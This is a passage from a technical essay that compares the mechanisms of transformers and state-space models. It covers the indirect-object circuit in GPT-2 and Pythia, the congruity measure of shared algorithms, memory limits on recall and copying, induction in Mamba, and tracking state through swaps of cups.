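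The first step takes place at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John". *Previous token heads* have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "and", which lets *induction heads* attend from the second "John" to "and". In the Lowestoft example, an induction head would copy the word it attends to. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output only to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate its first occurrence.

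At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up this information, which they use to steer the heads that choose the answer away from the name "John" and, more strongly, from the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first-step heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced Mary's lead by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Changing the name but not the position had less than a tenth of that effect.

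Three *name mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the scores of names they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, reducing the model's loss when it is wrong. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over if the name movers stop working. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent.

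With all the other heads fixed at their average outputs, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the lead. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the account holds, repeating both names should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added before the last clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John". But the account is incomplete. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal had very different effects on the circuit and on the whole model. Wang and colleagues also left the perceptron layers unexplained, although the model fails at the task without them.

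### The same steps in other models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all these components in GPT-2 medium, which has twice as many layers. The main difference they describe is that one negative head attends only to the second occurrence of the subject's name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model. By their measure, no other head contributed more to the right name's lead.

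In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 70 million, did not learn the task. The others performed it in the same three steps. They also had copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of earlier words that the model is already likely to predict. In these models, the heads mostly lower the score of "John", the name that occurs twice, which helps the model do the task.

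| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting the repeated name | Duplicate token and induction heads | The same | The same, but no duplicate token heads in the 160-million model |
| Steering attention away from it | S-inhibition heads | The same | The same |
| Copying the other name | Name mover heads | The same | The same |
| Lowering scores | Negative heads work against the right name | A negative head works against the wrong name | Copy suppression heads work against the wrong name |

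The match is less exact than the table suggests. For each step, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of disabling the heads they had classified with the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. The classified heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect at the last step and generally for more than half at the others, so unclassified parts of the models have a good deal of influence. The researchers also searched for kinds of head defined in earlier work, which is better for finding similarities than new mechanisms.

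### How different the families are

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite these papers for the claim that the Pythia models share one circuit and the GPT-2 models another. The evidence for this is weak. The appendix they cite from Tigges and colleagues' paper only defines the scores used to classify heads. The main text contrasts Pythia's helpful copy suppression heads with the harmful negative heads in the original circuit, but that circuit came from GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 medium's negative head is helpful too. Pythia-160M lacks duplicate token heads, but the larger Pythia models have them, as GPT-2 does, so this difference doesn't separate the two families either.

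The families do differ in design and training text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the activations at the input. Pythia instead rotates some of the values that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. In a GPT-2 layer, the perceptron works on the result of attention, whereas in a Pythia layer the two work in parallel on the same input. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, and EleutherAI trained Pythia on a mixture that includes books, scientific papers and computer code.

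How a model handles position could matter for this task. In GPT-2 small, the first-step heads might pass on the position code of the first "John", although Wang and colleagues did not confirm this. Pythia's S-inhibition heads also send a position signal, but the model has no position code to copy and must produce the signal another way. The two families could therefore share the three steps but carry out the first differently.

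### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva wanted to find out whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They call an algorithmic description of a model an interpretation, and any model that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. For example, one researcher might describe a network as sorting a list in ascending order and checking that neighbours differ by one. Another might say that it sorts the list the same way and checks that each number is one more than the last. Any network that fits one description fits the other, so they are equivalent. A network that looks for repeated numbers without sorting fits neither, even if it always gives the same answers.

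The definition depends on which translations from a network's states to the terms of a description count as acceptable. Sun and Toneva prove that with no restrictions on these translations, it would reduce to having the same outputs. They also turn the definition into a distance between two interpretations. They measure how far each implementation of either interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other, and the distance is the largest of these gaps.

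Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva compare the models' activations instead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of two models' activations sets upper and lower limits on the distance between their interpretations. The upper limit also includes the spread among the implementations of each interpretation, so it is too loose to be of much use if very different networks can fit the same interpretation.

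### The congruity algorithm

Sun and Toneva's practical measure is called congruity. For two models, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that do not matter for the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took the heads outside the circuit and replaced their outputs with those from the same sentence with the names swapped.
2. Run the models and their variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
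3. Measure the distance between any two models by finding the linear map (a fixed set of weighted sums) that best converts the activations of one into those of the other. Do this in both directions and keep the larger error.
4. Check whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. Then check whether the second model is at least as close to its own variant as to the first.
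5. Repeat this with new variants. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of "yes" answers to the two checks, congruity is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two models have the same implementations, and the variants are a fair sample of them, each model is as likely to be closer to the other model as to its own variant, so both proportions are one half and congruity is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, both proportions are 1 and congruity is 0. Proportions of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3.

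The formula can also give a high value to models that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, and the second's are scattered widely around them. The first model's variants are always closest to each other, so p₁ is 1. But each variant of the second model may be closer to the cluster in the middle than to another variant on the far side, so p₂ is close to 0 and congruity is close to 1. A high value is good evidence of a shared algorithm only if both proportions are near one half.

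### Six ways to check a permutation

To calibrate the measure, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six methods for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats by counting, since ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include them all. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

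Sun and Toneva hand-coded a transformer for each method. They then trained 100 more transformers per method, with different numbers of layers and heads, so that interventions on them had the same effects as interventions on the hand-coded one. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The measure thus distinguished between methods that give the same answers, and it gave intermediate values to pairs of methods that share a first step.

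### Congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia

For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, it was higher between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. They could not explain this, but they suggest that the name mover heads might be subtly similar. Another possibility is that the variants of one model were more scattered than those of the other, which would show up in p₁ and p₂ separately.

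The low value between the families is weaker evidence of different algorithms than the calibration suggests. In the permutation experiment, the implementations of each method were 100 separately trained networks. For the language models, the implementations were altered copies of a single network, with the same weights and the same way of encoding position. All the Pythia models also learned from the same text. Their activations might be similar for these reasons, whatever algorithm they use. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare models from different families that are known to share an algorithm, or models from one family that are known to use different ones. The sample is also small, because the GPT-2 circuits that Sun and Toneva rely on come from only two models, which form a single pair.

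The measure depends on knowing which parts of a model are unimportant. Sun and Toneva reply that this is easier than finding the whole circuit, because it only requires identifying parts that can be removed individually without changing the behaviour. But this test can wrongly classify GPT-2 small's backup name movers as unimportant, because removing one may change little while the regular name movers are working, even though the backups matter when the regular ones fail.

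A linear comparison can also miss a shared algorithm. Two of the networks that learned modular addition might both use the clock method but place the numbers on circles of different frequencies. No linear map turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another, so the networks would look unrelated. Conversely, two models could look alike because they store similar information about the names, even if they use it differently. Sun and Toneva note that their framework allows other measures of similarity.

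Congruity scores are not comparable from one experiment to the next. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a congruity of 0.48 over all words. That is higher than the average within the sorting group, even though predicting words and identifying parts of speech are no more alike than two ways of checking a sorted list. These experiments used only transformers, so they do not show whether the measure would work between a transformer and a state-space model.

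### What an architecture can do and what training produces

A transformer large enough for both permutation methods can sort with one set of weights and count with another, just as the laptop can run either bubble sort or quicksort. But Sun and Toneva trained their networks to follow particular methods, so the experiment shows what the architecture allows, not what ordinary training would produce.

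The two GPT-2 models show that ordinary training can also lead to different mechanisms. GPT-2 medium's negative head does something different from GPT-2 small's negative heads, although the medium model has more layers and more values at each word, and so should have room for similar heads. It would be misleading to say that the head in GPT-2 medium "hedges", though that might be a good description of the heads in GPT-2 small.

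Imitating one family with the other should not take much more. Two Pythia layers can imitate one GPT-2 layer if the first uses only its attention and the second only its perceptron, with some additional computation to supply the position codes. This does not show whether the models' suppressing heads work for or against the right answer. Path patching shows that "spots the repeated name", "steers attention away from it" and "copies the other name" fit both families, and a congruity of 0.13 is not a good enough reason to abandon those descriptions.

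A trained model may perform well below what a small change to it would allow. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium descriptions of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model was right 49.6 per cent of the time. It shared 78 per cent of its important heads with the names task, but it relied on heads that pointed towards the right colour. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more like the one for names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The heads that copy the answer could already use a good inhibition signal that the trained model did not supply.

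Training is nevertheless more regular than the range of possible weights would suggest. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began moving names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the three steps stayed the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that in Pythia-14M, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training from every random start. These findings give researchers some reason to expect familiar circuits in a new, similar model. Theorems about what transformers can simulate don't provide such a reason, because they apply equally to weights that no training run would reach.

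## Retrieval from context in transformers and state-space models

GPT-2 and Pythia both keep a record of every earlier token. In the Lowestoft example, only the transformer does, and the state-space model has to rely on its fixed-size state. Whether a state-space model can efficiently imitate a transformer depends on the kind of attention and the length of the text. A fixed-size state can reproduce linear attention exactly and with less memory, but no fixed-size state is large enough to reproduce softmax attention, which most transformers use, for every text.

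### Attention as a running sum

For each token, an attention head calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it passes on. At position i, its output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)

where the sums run over every token j up to i, and sim measures how well a query matches a key. Most transformers use softmax attention, in which sim(q, k) is the exponential of a multiple of the dot product q·k (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). The head has to keep all the keys, because every new query needs a new exponential for each of them.

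Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. The query is then a common factor of every term, so it can move outside the sums:

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZᵢ, where Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

Here S is a matrix and Z is a list. Each new token adds to both, and the model can then discard the token's key and value. A transformer with this *linear attention* is therefore a recurrent network with S and Z as its state. If each key and value has 64 numbers, the state has 4,160 numbers however long the text is. Storing every key and value separately takes 128 numbers per token, which is more than the state needs from the 33rd token onwards. Katharopoulos and colleagues report that their model generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster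 than an ordinary transformer.

In a small example, the model retrieves a value less accurately than softmax attention can. Suppose a text associates the key (1, 0) with the value 3 and the key (0, 1) with the value 5, and that φ leaves keys unchanged. Then S is (3, 5), Z is (1, 1), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. If the text then associates the key (0.6, 0.8) with 10, S becomes (9, 13) and Z becomes (1.6, 1.8), so the same query returns 9/1.6, or about 5.6. The new key overlaps with the old ones because lists of two numbers can point in at most two mutually perpendicular directions. Softmax attention also mixes the three values, but if it multiplies the dot products by 20, it gives the right key about 3,000 times the weight of the next closest key and returns 3.002.

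No finite φ can reproduce the exponential exactly. The exponential of x is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on, and each power of the dot product needs its own entries in φ(q) and φ(k), so both would have to be infinitely long. A designer can stop at the squared term, but in the example the right key's weight would then be only 2.6 times the next-highest weight.

### State space duality

State-space models have a different origin, in equations for systems that change continuously over time. In Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the general form is

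hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

where x is the input, h the state and y the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the input enters the state, and C how the model reads the state. In Mamba, a state-space model that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, all three depend on the current token, so some tokens can change the state a lot and others hardly at all.

Suppose that A is just a number a between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole state by the same factor. Substituting each state into the next then gives

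yₜ = Σₛ (aₜ × … × aₛ₊₁)(Cₜ·Bₛ) xₛ

This is linear attention without the division by φ(q)ᵀZ, and with a discount for older tokens. C is the query, B is the key and x is the value. If a is 0.9 at every step, a token ten steps back has 35 per cent of the weight it would have without the discount. If a is 0 at some step, the model erases everything from earlier steps. Dao and Gu call this correspondence state space duality. They also prove a converse, that any attention method based on a φ of this kind must be a state-space model if it has a fast recurrent form.

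The proposition that models warrant shared concepts when one can imitate the other with little computation works well here. Under the duality, "query", "key" and "value" all have counterparts, and translating between the two forms requires only renaming. But the duality also causes a problem for words that describe procedures, because the same function can be computed by a recurrent algorithm or by a quadratic one, which compares every token with every earlier token. Dao and Gu complain that people often confuse attention as a function with the usual algorithm for computing it. With lists of 64 numbers, the quadratic algorithm needs fewer multiplications for short texts, and the recurrent algorithm needs fewer beyond a length somewhere between 100 and 200 tokens. Dao and Gu's program divides the text into blocks, compares tokens within each block, and passes a state from one block to the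 next. It ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's original program.

Engineers can therefore train a model with pairwise comparisons and then run the same weights as a recurrence. Whether the model "compares the current token with each earlier one" depends on which program they run, even when what the model has learned stays the same. Pylyshyn would count the choice of program as part of the architecture. Training determines which keys match which queries, and those matches are the same in both forms.

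The duality has limits. The original Mamba lets different parts of the state shrink at different rates, and its quadratic form no longer looks like attention. More importantly, Dao and Gu emphasise that the duality does not cover softmax attention, because the exponential has no finite φ. Their title, *Transformers are SSMs*, is therefore true only of certain transformers, which do not include GPT-2 or Pythia.

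### What a fixed state cannot hold

A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits of information, so 1,000 such tokens carry about 15,600 bits. To repeat them, a recurrent model must hold all of this information in its state when it starts writing. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this limit for every model with a fixed-size state.

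A state of m bits can take 2ᵐ different values. If two different texts lead to the same value, the model produces the same copy for both, and at least one copy is wrong. The model can therefore correctly copy at most 2ᵐ of the Dᴸ possible texts of length L, where D is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If the state is ten bits too small to distinguish all of these texts, the model can copy at most about one in a thousand. This limit holds regardless of the number of weights or the time spent on each token. Hennie's proof about palindromes relied on a similar limit on the information passing between the two sides of a tape.

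Transformers can copy much longer texts than state-space models can. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original, and writes the token that follows them. It can fail only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the original. For 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of such a repeat is below 0.04 per cent even when n is 2. The transformer's vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

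The transformer still has to store the text, though, and the theorem implies that no model could copy random text with much less memory. The transformer's advantage is that its memory, by design, grows in proportion to the text's length. A recurrent network whose memory grew the same way could easily imitate it.

Looking up a single item can require as much memory as copying everything. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an index lookup task, in which a model reads N symbols and then a number, and has to return the symbol at that position. If Alice has the symbols and Bob has the number, Alice can run a recurrent network on the symbols and send Bob its state, and Bob can feed in the number to get the answer. Alice doesn't know which position Bob will ask about, so the state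 must contain every symbol. If each unit of the state stores p bits, the network needs at least N/p units.

A one-layer transformer can do the task using lists of numbers whose length grows like the logarithm of N. It labels each position with one such list, chosen so that the dot product of a label with itself is at least 3/4 and with any other label at most 1/4. Taking exponentials magnifies the difference. With 1,000 positions, multiplying the dot products by 17 before taking exponentials gives the right position more than four fifths of the total weight. Without the exponential, the other positions could together outweigh it by more than 300 to 1. The lower bound for recurrent networks also applies to linear attention, which omits the exponential.

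Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a similar bound for finding the stored example most similar to a new one. Some other tasks favour recurrent networks. For example, a small recurrent network can check some nested brackets at any length, while a single-layer transformer needs a size proportional to N to check them.

### Whether the limits matter in practice

Real texts are finite, and engineers can choose a state large enough for the texts they expect. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that for a one-layer network with 128 units of 64 bits each, their bound rules out index lookup only on texts longer than 8,000 symbols. If the limits never applied at the lengths people use, a defender of the proposition could argue that imitation is feasible in practice and that the two designs warrant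 the same vocabulary.

However, the recurrent models failed long before their states were full. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. When trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, a transformer with a specially designed position encoding copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly, while Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50. Mamba's state cannot have been full at that point, because 50 random letters carry only about 235 bits, which would fit into eight 32-bit numbers.

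In the index lookup experiments, recurrent models with up to six layers and a width of 256 became less accurate on texts of more than 100 symbols, and ten times as much training did not fix this. A transformer with one layer and a width of 64 was almost perfect within a few thousand training steps.

State-space models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. Mamba was generally slightly better than Pythia at predicting the next token in their shared training data. But when Jelassi and colleagues gave the models a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion) once the list had at least 70 entries. The largest Mamba could copy some natural passages of 300 tokens, but none after the researchers shuffled the words. Shuffled text is harder to compress, which suggests the model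 relied on compression to copy the natural passages.

These results from early 2024 do not apply to every later fixed-state model. Later that year, Dao and Gu tested Mamba-2, their successor to Mamba, on a demanding recall task. Its accuracy improved consistently with state size, and it did better than a small transformer with softmax attention. It also outperformed the original Mamba at the same state size, though Dao and Gu were unsure why. Research on the limits of fixed-state recall continued in 2026, for example in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*.

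The measured failures answer the objection, but the theorem does not explain them. It shows that a model must fail when its state is too small for the text, and these states were large enough. One likely reason for the failures is the way a model reads its state. A 64-by-64 matrix of 16-bit numbers has room for about 4,200 random tokens if the encoding is perfect. But at most 64 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and after that new associations start to interfere with old ones, like the third key in the earlier example. A real model has many such matrices and can tolerate some interference, so 64 is not a strict limit, but a count of bits can still overstate what the model can retrieve. Training may also fail to find a good encoding that would fit in the state.

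Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues supports the view that the amount to be stored matters more than input length. They gave models a string and a short sequence from it, and asked for the tokens that followed the sequence. When the sequence came after the string, recurrent models did badly on strings longer than the 30-token maximum used in training. When the sequence came first, the same kind of model was perfect on longer strings too, because it could store only the sequence until it appeared in the string.

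### Induction in small models

The usual explanation is that a transformer completes the Lowestoft example by induction, which takes two steps. In the first layer, attention copies information about the preceding phrase to the position of "Lowestoft". In the second layer, an induction head compares the current phrase with this information and copies the town's name. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), induction heads appear in transformers with at least two layers, and prediction error drops noticeably when they appear.

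Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether other architectures learn the same two steps. They trained small models on associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" followed by "C", and should answer "3". The letters are keys and the numbers are values, much as in attention, and the final letter is the query. Each text had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

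The researchers replaced the relevant key with a different one, which normally made the model fail. They then restored the original activations at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer came back. If restoring the value's position is enough, the first layer must have stored information about the key there, as induction requires. If restoring the query's position is enough, the first layer must have done the retrieval already. For models with a width of 256, the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, was:

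| Model | Unaltered | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 100 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Based | 99 | 7 | 99 | 7 |
| Mamba | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 |

Based combines linear attention with short convolutions, which mix each token with a few tokens just before it. Its state has a fixed size, like Mamba's, but under the interventions its retrieval mechanism resembled the transformer's. Grouping models by retrieval mechanism therefore gives different groups than grouping them by whether their state has a fixed size, as in the theorems about memory.

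Arora and colleagues at first classed Mamba's method as "direct retrieval", but later concluded that it uses induction. Mamba could not learn the task without its short convolutions. When the researchers restored activations inside a layer, they found that the convolution in the first layer carried information about a key past its value to the next key. In "A 2 C 3", information about A reaches the position of C, where information about 2 is also available. The rest of the layer then handles retrieval. Of the ten trained Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, nine worked this way, and the tenth moved the information to the value.

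The earlier tests treated a whole layer as one step, so two operations inside it looked like one, much as with Blass and colleagues' search and table lookup. The new verdict also depends on defining induction broadly, as any process that first associates a key with its value and then retrieves that value. This definition seems reasonable for explaining how the model finds the answer, but someone repairing a faulty model would also need to know that Mamba puts the association in a different place.

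The same architecture can use different mechanisms for different tasks. Arora and colleagues designed another test in which related symbols form a tree and may be far apart. A sentence such as "John had some chicken" is similar, because other words can come between the person and the food. On this task, Mamba without its short convolutions still gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4 per cent at a width of 256. Interventions showed that it was now using two layers in the same way as the transformer. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether a Mamba model "does induction like a transformer".

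### Gathering and aggregating in large models

Small models trained on artificial tasks may differ from large language models. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, two state-space models based on Mamba and Mamba-2, and a hybrid. One of its main tests is MMLU, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects by giving the letter of the right option.

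They describe a mechanism with two kinds of head. A *gather head* summarises each option at the position of its last token, and an *aggregate head* combines these summaries, giving more weight to the one for the correct option. In the Lowestoft example, similar heads could collect information about the earlier phrase in one place and retrieve it later.

To find these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed layers from the end until accuracy on MMLU collapsed, and kept the smallest version that still worked. This version answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly even when they removed all but one attention head from each of its last two layers. Removing either remaining head reduced accuracy to about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, but the model's average score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39 per cent. The two heads were evidently necessary for matching answers to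 letters, but made little difference to the model's general knowledge.

Bick and colleagues also found small numbers of gather and aggregate heads in the state-space models. To compare the two designs, they described a state-space model's layers as attention patterns, using a translation like the one behind state space duality. The state-space models had smoother patterns, so they had trouble switching sharply from one token to another and needed more heads to perform similarly. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the difference in performance between the two designs to these few heads.

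This account seemed to conflict with the finding of "direct retrieval" in Mamba. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the other researchers' use of artificial tasks and models with at most three layers. The discovery of two steps inside Mamba's layers resolves much of the disagreement. But one of the two large state-space models was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, so it is weak evidence that different designs converge on the same mechanism. The other model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is better evidence.

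Hybrid models show where attention is most useful. Dao and Gu compared the perplexity of models with 350 million parameters and 48 layers (lower perplexity means better text prediction). A model made only of Mamba-2 layers scored 8.60 and a transformer scored 8.68, but replacing six of the Mamba-2 layers with attention reduced perplexity to 8.26. Dao and Gu suggested that the attention layers handle retrieval, so the model does not have to compress everything into its state. The later study of heads supports this, since hybrids trained from scratch used attention for aggregating. In an already trained state-space model, replacing a single gather or aggregate head with attention improved MMLU accuracy much more than adding attention anywhere else.

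Two architectures can share representations as well as mechanisms. *Towards Universality* (2024), which studies similarity across language model architectures, treats research on shared representations separately from research on shared circuits. A transformer and a Mamba model might both have a feature that is active for the names of ports. This would justify saying that both "represent" ports, but it would not show how either model carries the name "Lowestoft" from the beginning of the text to the end. Justifying a term such as "look up" requires combining evidence about features with interventions on the route that the information takes.

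### "Look up", "attend" and "remember"

On a short text, "looks up" can describe both models. If someone changes the first "Lowestoft" to "Grimsby", both should answer "Grimsby". In the small models, the similarity extends beyond behaviour, since interventions show that even Mamba first associates a key with its value and later uses a query to retrieve it. Saying that such a model looks up the answer is informative because the model could instead have guessed from town names in its training data.

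Describing retrieval in both architectures as "lookup" can lead to wrong predictions as the text gets longer. Looking up a number in a printed phone book gives the same answer however many other entries the book contains. Softmax attention comes close to this when its scores are sharp enough. It should have more trouble with entries that look alike, and the transformer that copied random letters did. Its accuracy was steady when test strings contained two identical sequences of up to four letters, but fell when the repeated sequences had five or more. This suggests that it was searching for matches of about five letters. In a state of fixed size, even a new entry that is unlike the old ones may interfere with them. An explanation of why Mamba loses phone numbers needs to include this interference, which the word "lookup" leaves out.

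"Attends" can mean two things. If it means that some earlier tokens contribute more than others to the output, it applies to state-space models through the duality, and this sense helped researchers locate the heads that matter. If it means that the model calculates a separate score for each earlier token, whether it applies depends on how the model runs. A transformer with softmax attention calculates these scores, but a state-space model running as a recurrence contains no single value that corresponds to the weight one token gives another. An experimenter therefore couldn't alter just that weight by changing the state alone. A researcher can still say that the state-space model attends to "Lowestoft" when describing what influences its answer, but not when explaining how much memory it uses.

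Both models "remember" the phrase in the sense that they still carry information about it. Explanations of failure again require more care. A transformer keeps its records of the phrase while the phrase is in its context, even when it gives the wrong answer, so a different question or a change to a later head may recover the name. A state-space model may have lost the information altogether, in which case no later step can recover it. "It forgot" is the right explanation only in that case. The failures on short strings show that the loss has to be checked, because the state had room for the information and the model may have stored it in a form it could not read.

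The difference affects where a question should go in the prompt. A transformer keeps records of the whole phone book whether the name to look up comes before or after it. If the name comes first, a state-space model needs to store only that name and its number.

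## Tracking state: step-by-step recurrence and shallow parallel computation

Some tasks need very little memory but require a model to update it after every token. Suppose a street performer puts a ball under the leftmost of three cups and then repeatedly swaps two of the cups. To follow the trick, we only have to remember where the ball is. Even with five cups and a different object under each, there are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to record the current one, however long the performer goes on. The memory limits that stop a state-space model from copying a long text therefore don't matter here.

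The cups are an example of a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input. The rule can be written qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where q is the state, σ the input and δ the rule. For the cups, the state is the position of the ball (or the arrangement of all the objects), and each input is a swap. A model tracks the state if it reads the inputs and gives the correct state after each one. It needs the same ability to follow a story in which characters trade belongings, or a program that reassigns its variables.

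### Eight steps or three rounds

Suppose the performer makes these eight swaps: left and middle, middle and right, left and middle, middle and right, left and right, left and middle, left and right, middle and right. A recurrent network can apply the swaps one at a time. The ball starts on the left, and its positions after each swap are middle, right, right, middle, middle, left, right and middle. This takes eight updates, and none can begin until the one before it has finished.

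We can also combine the swaps before finding out where the ball is. Swapping left and middle and then middle and right takes a ball from the left to the right, from the middle to the left, and from the right to the middle. We can work out the effect of all four pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and the fours into one rearrangement:

| Swaps combined | From the left | From the middle | From the right |
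| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | right | left | middle |
| 3–4 | right | left | middle |
| 5–6 | right | left | middle |
| 7–8 | middle | right | left |
| 1–4 | middle | right | left |
| 5–8 | left | middle | right |
| 1–8 | middle | right | left |

The last row shows that a ball from the left ends up in the middle, as before, but finding this took three rounds instead of eight steps. The method works because the swaps can be grouped in any way that keeps their order. A million swaps would need 20 rounds. The parallel machines behind the parallel computation thesis use the same doubling trick.

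A transformer can carry out each round in one layer or a few. To get all eight answers instead of only the last, every position combines its record with an earlier one. Position 5, for example, covers swaps 4–5 after one round, 2–5 after two, and 1–5 after three. This takes 17 combinations, compared with eight updates in the recurrent network, but still only three rounds.

### Shortcuts and where they fail

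*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can track any finite automaton over T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any T. The simplest example is a light switch, where each input either toggles the light or does nothing. Attention can add up the toggles in a single layer, and a perceptron can compute whether the total is odd. Tracking the order of three cups also reduces to counting. Every arrangement of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly followed by one particular swap. A network can first compute whether the number of swaps up to each point is odd or even, then add or subtract each rotation accordingly.

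Liu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that every solvable automaton can be built from counters that wrap around and memory units that can be overwritten. Shuffling up to four cups is solvable, but shuffling five is not. Whether a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track five cups depends on whether two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that can count, and NC¹ contains those that circuits with simpler gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists think that the classes differ, in which case no such transformer can track five cups.

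These proofs show what suitable weights could do, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including one that tracks the order of five objects as they are shuffled, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. But training was unstable, and more complicated automata needed deeper networks.

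The shortcuts failed on unusual inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the light switch task with toggles making up about half the inputs. Accuracy fell when they changed that proportion or tested sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, remained perfect in both cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer counts the toggles and has learned which counts are odd, so it makes mistakes on counts that were rare in training. "Counts the toggles" is therefore a better explanation of the transformer than "remembers whether the light is on", although both fit its answers on ordinary inputs.

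### State-space models share the limit

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that two of the best-known state-space models, Mamba and the earlier S4, cannot track five cups with a fixed number of layers, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. An LSTM can, even though both kinds of model process tokens one after another.

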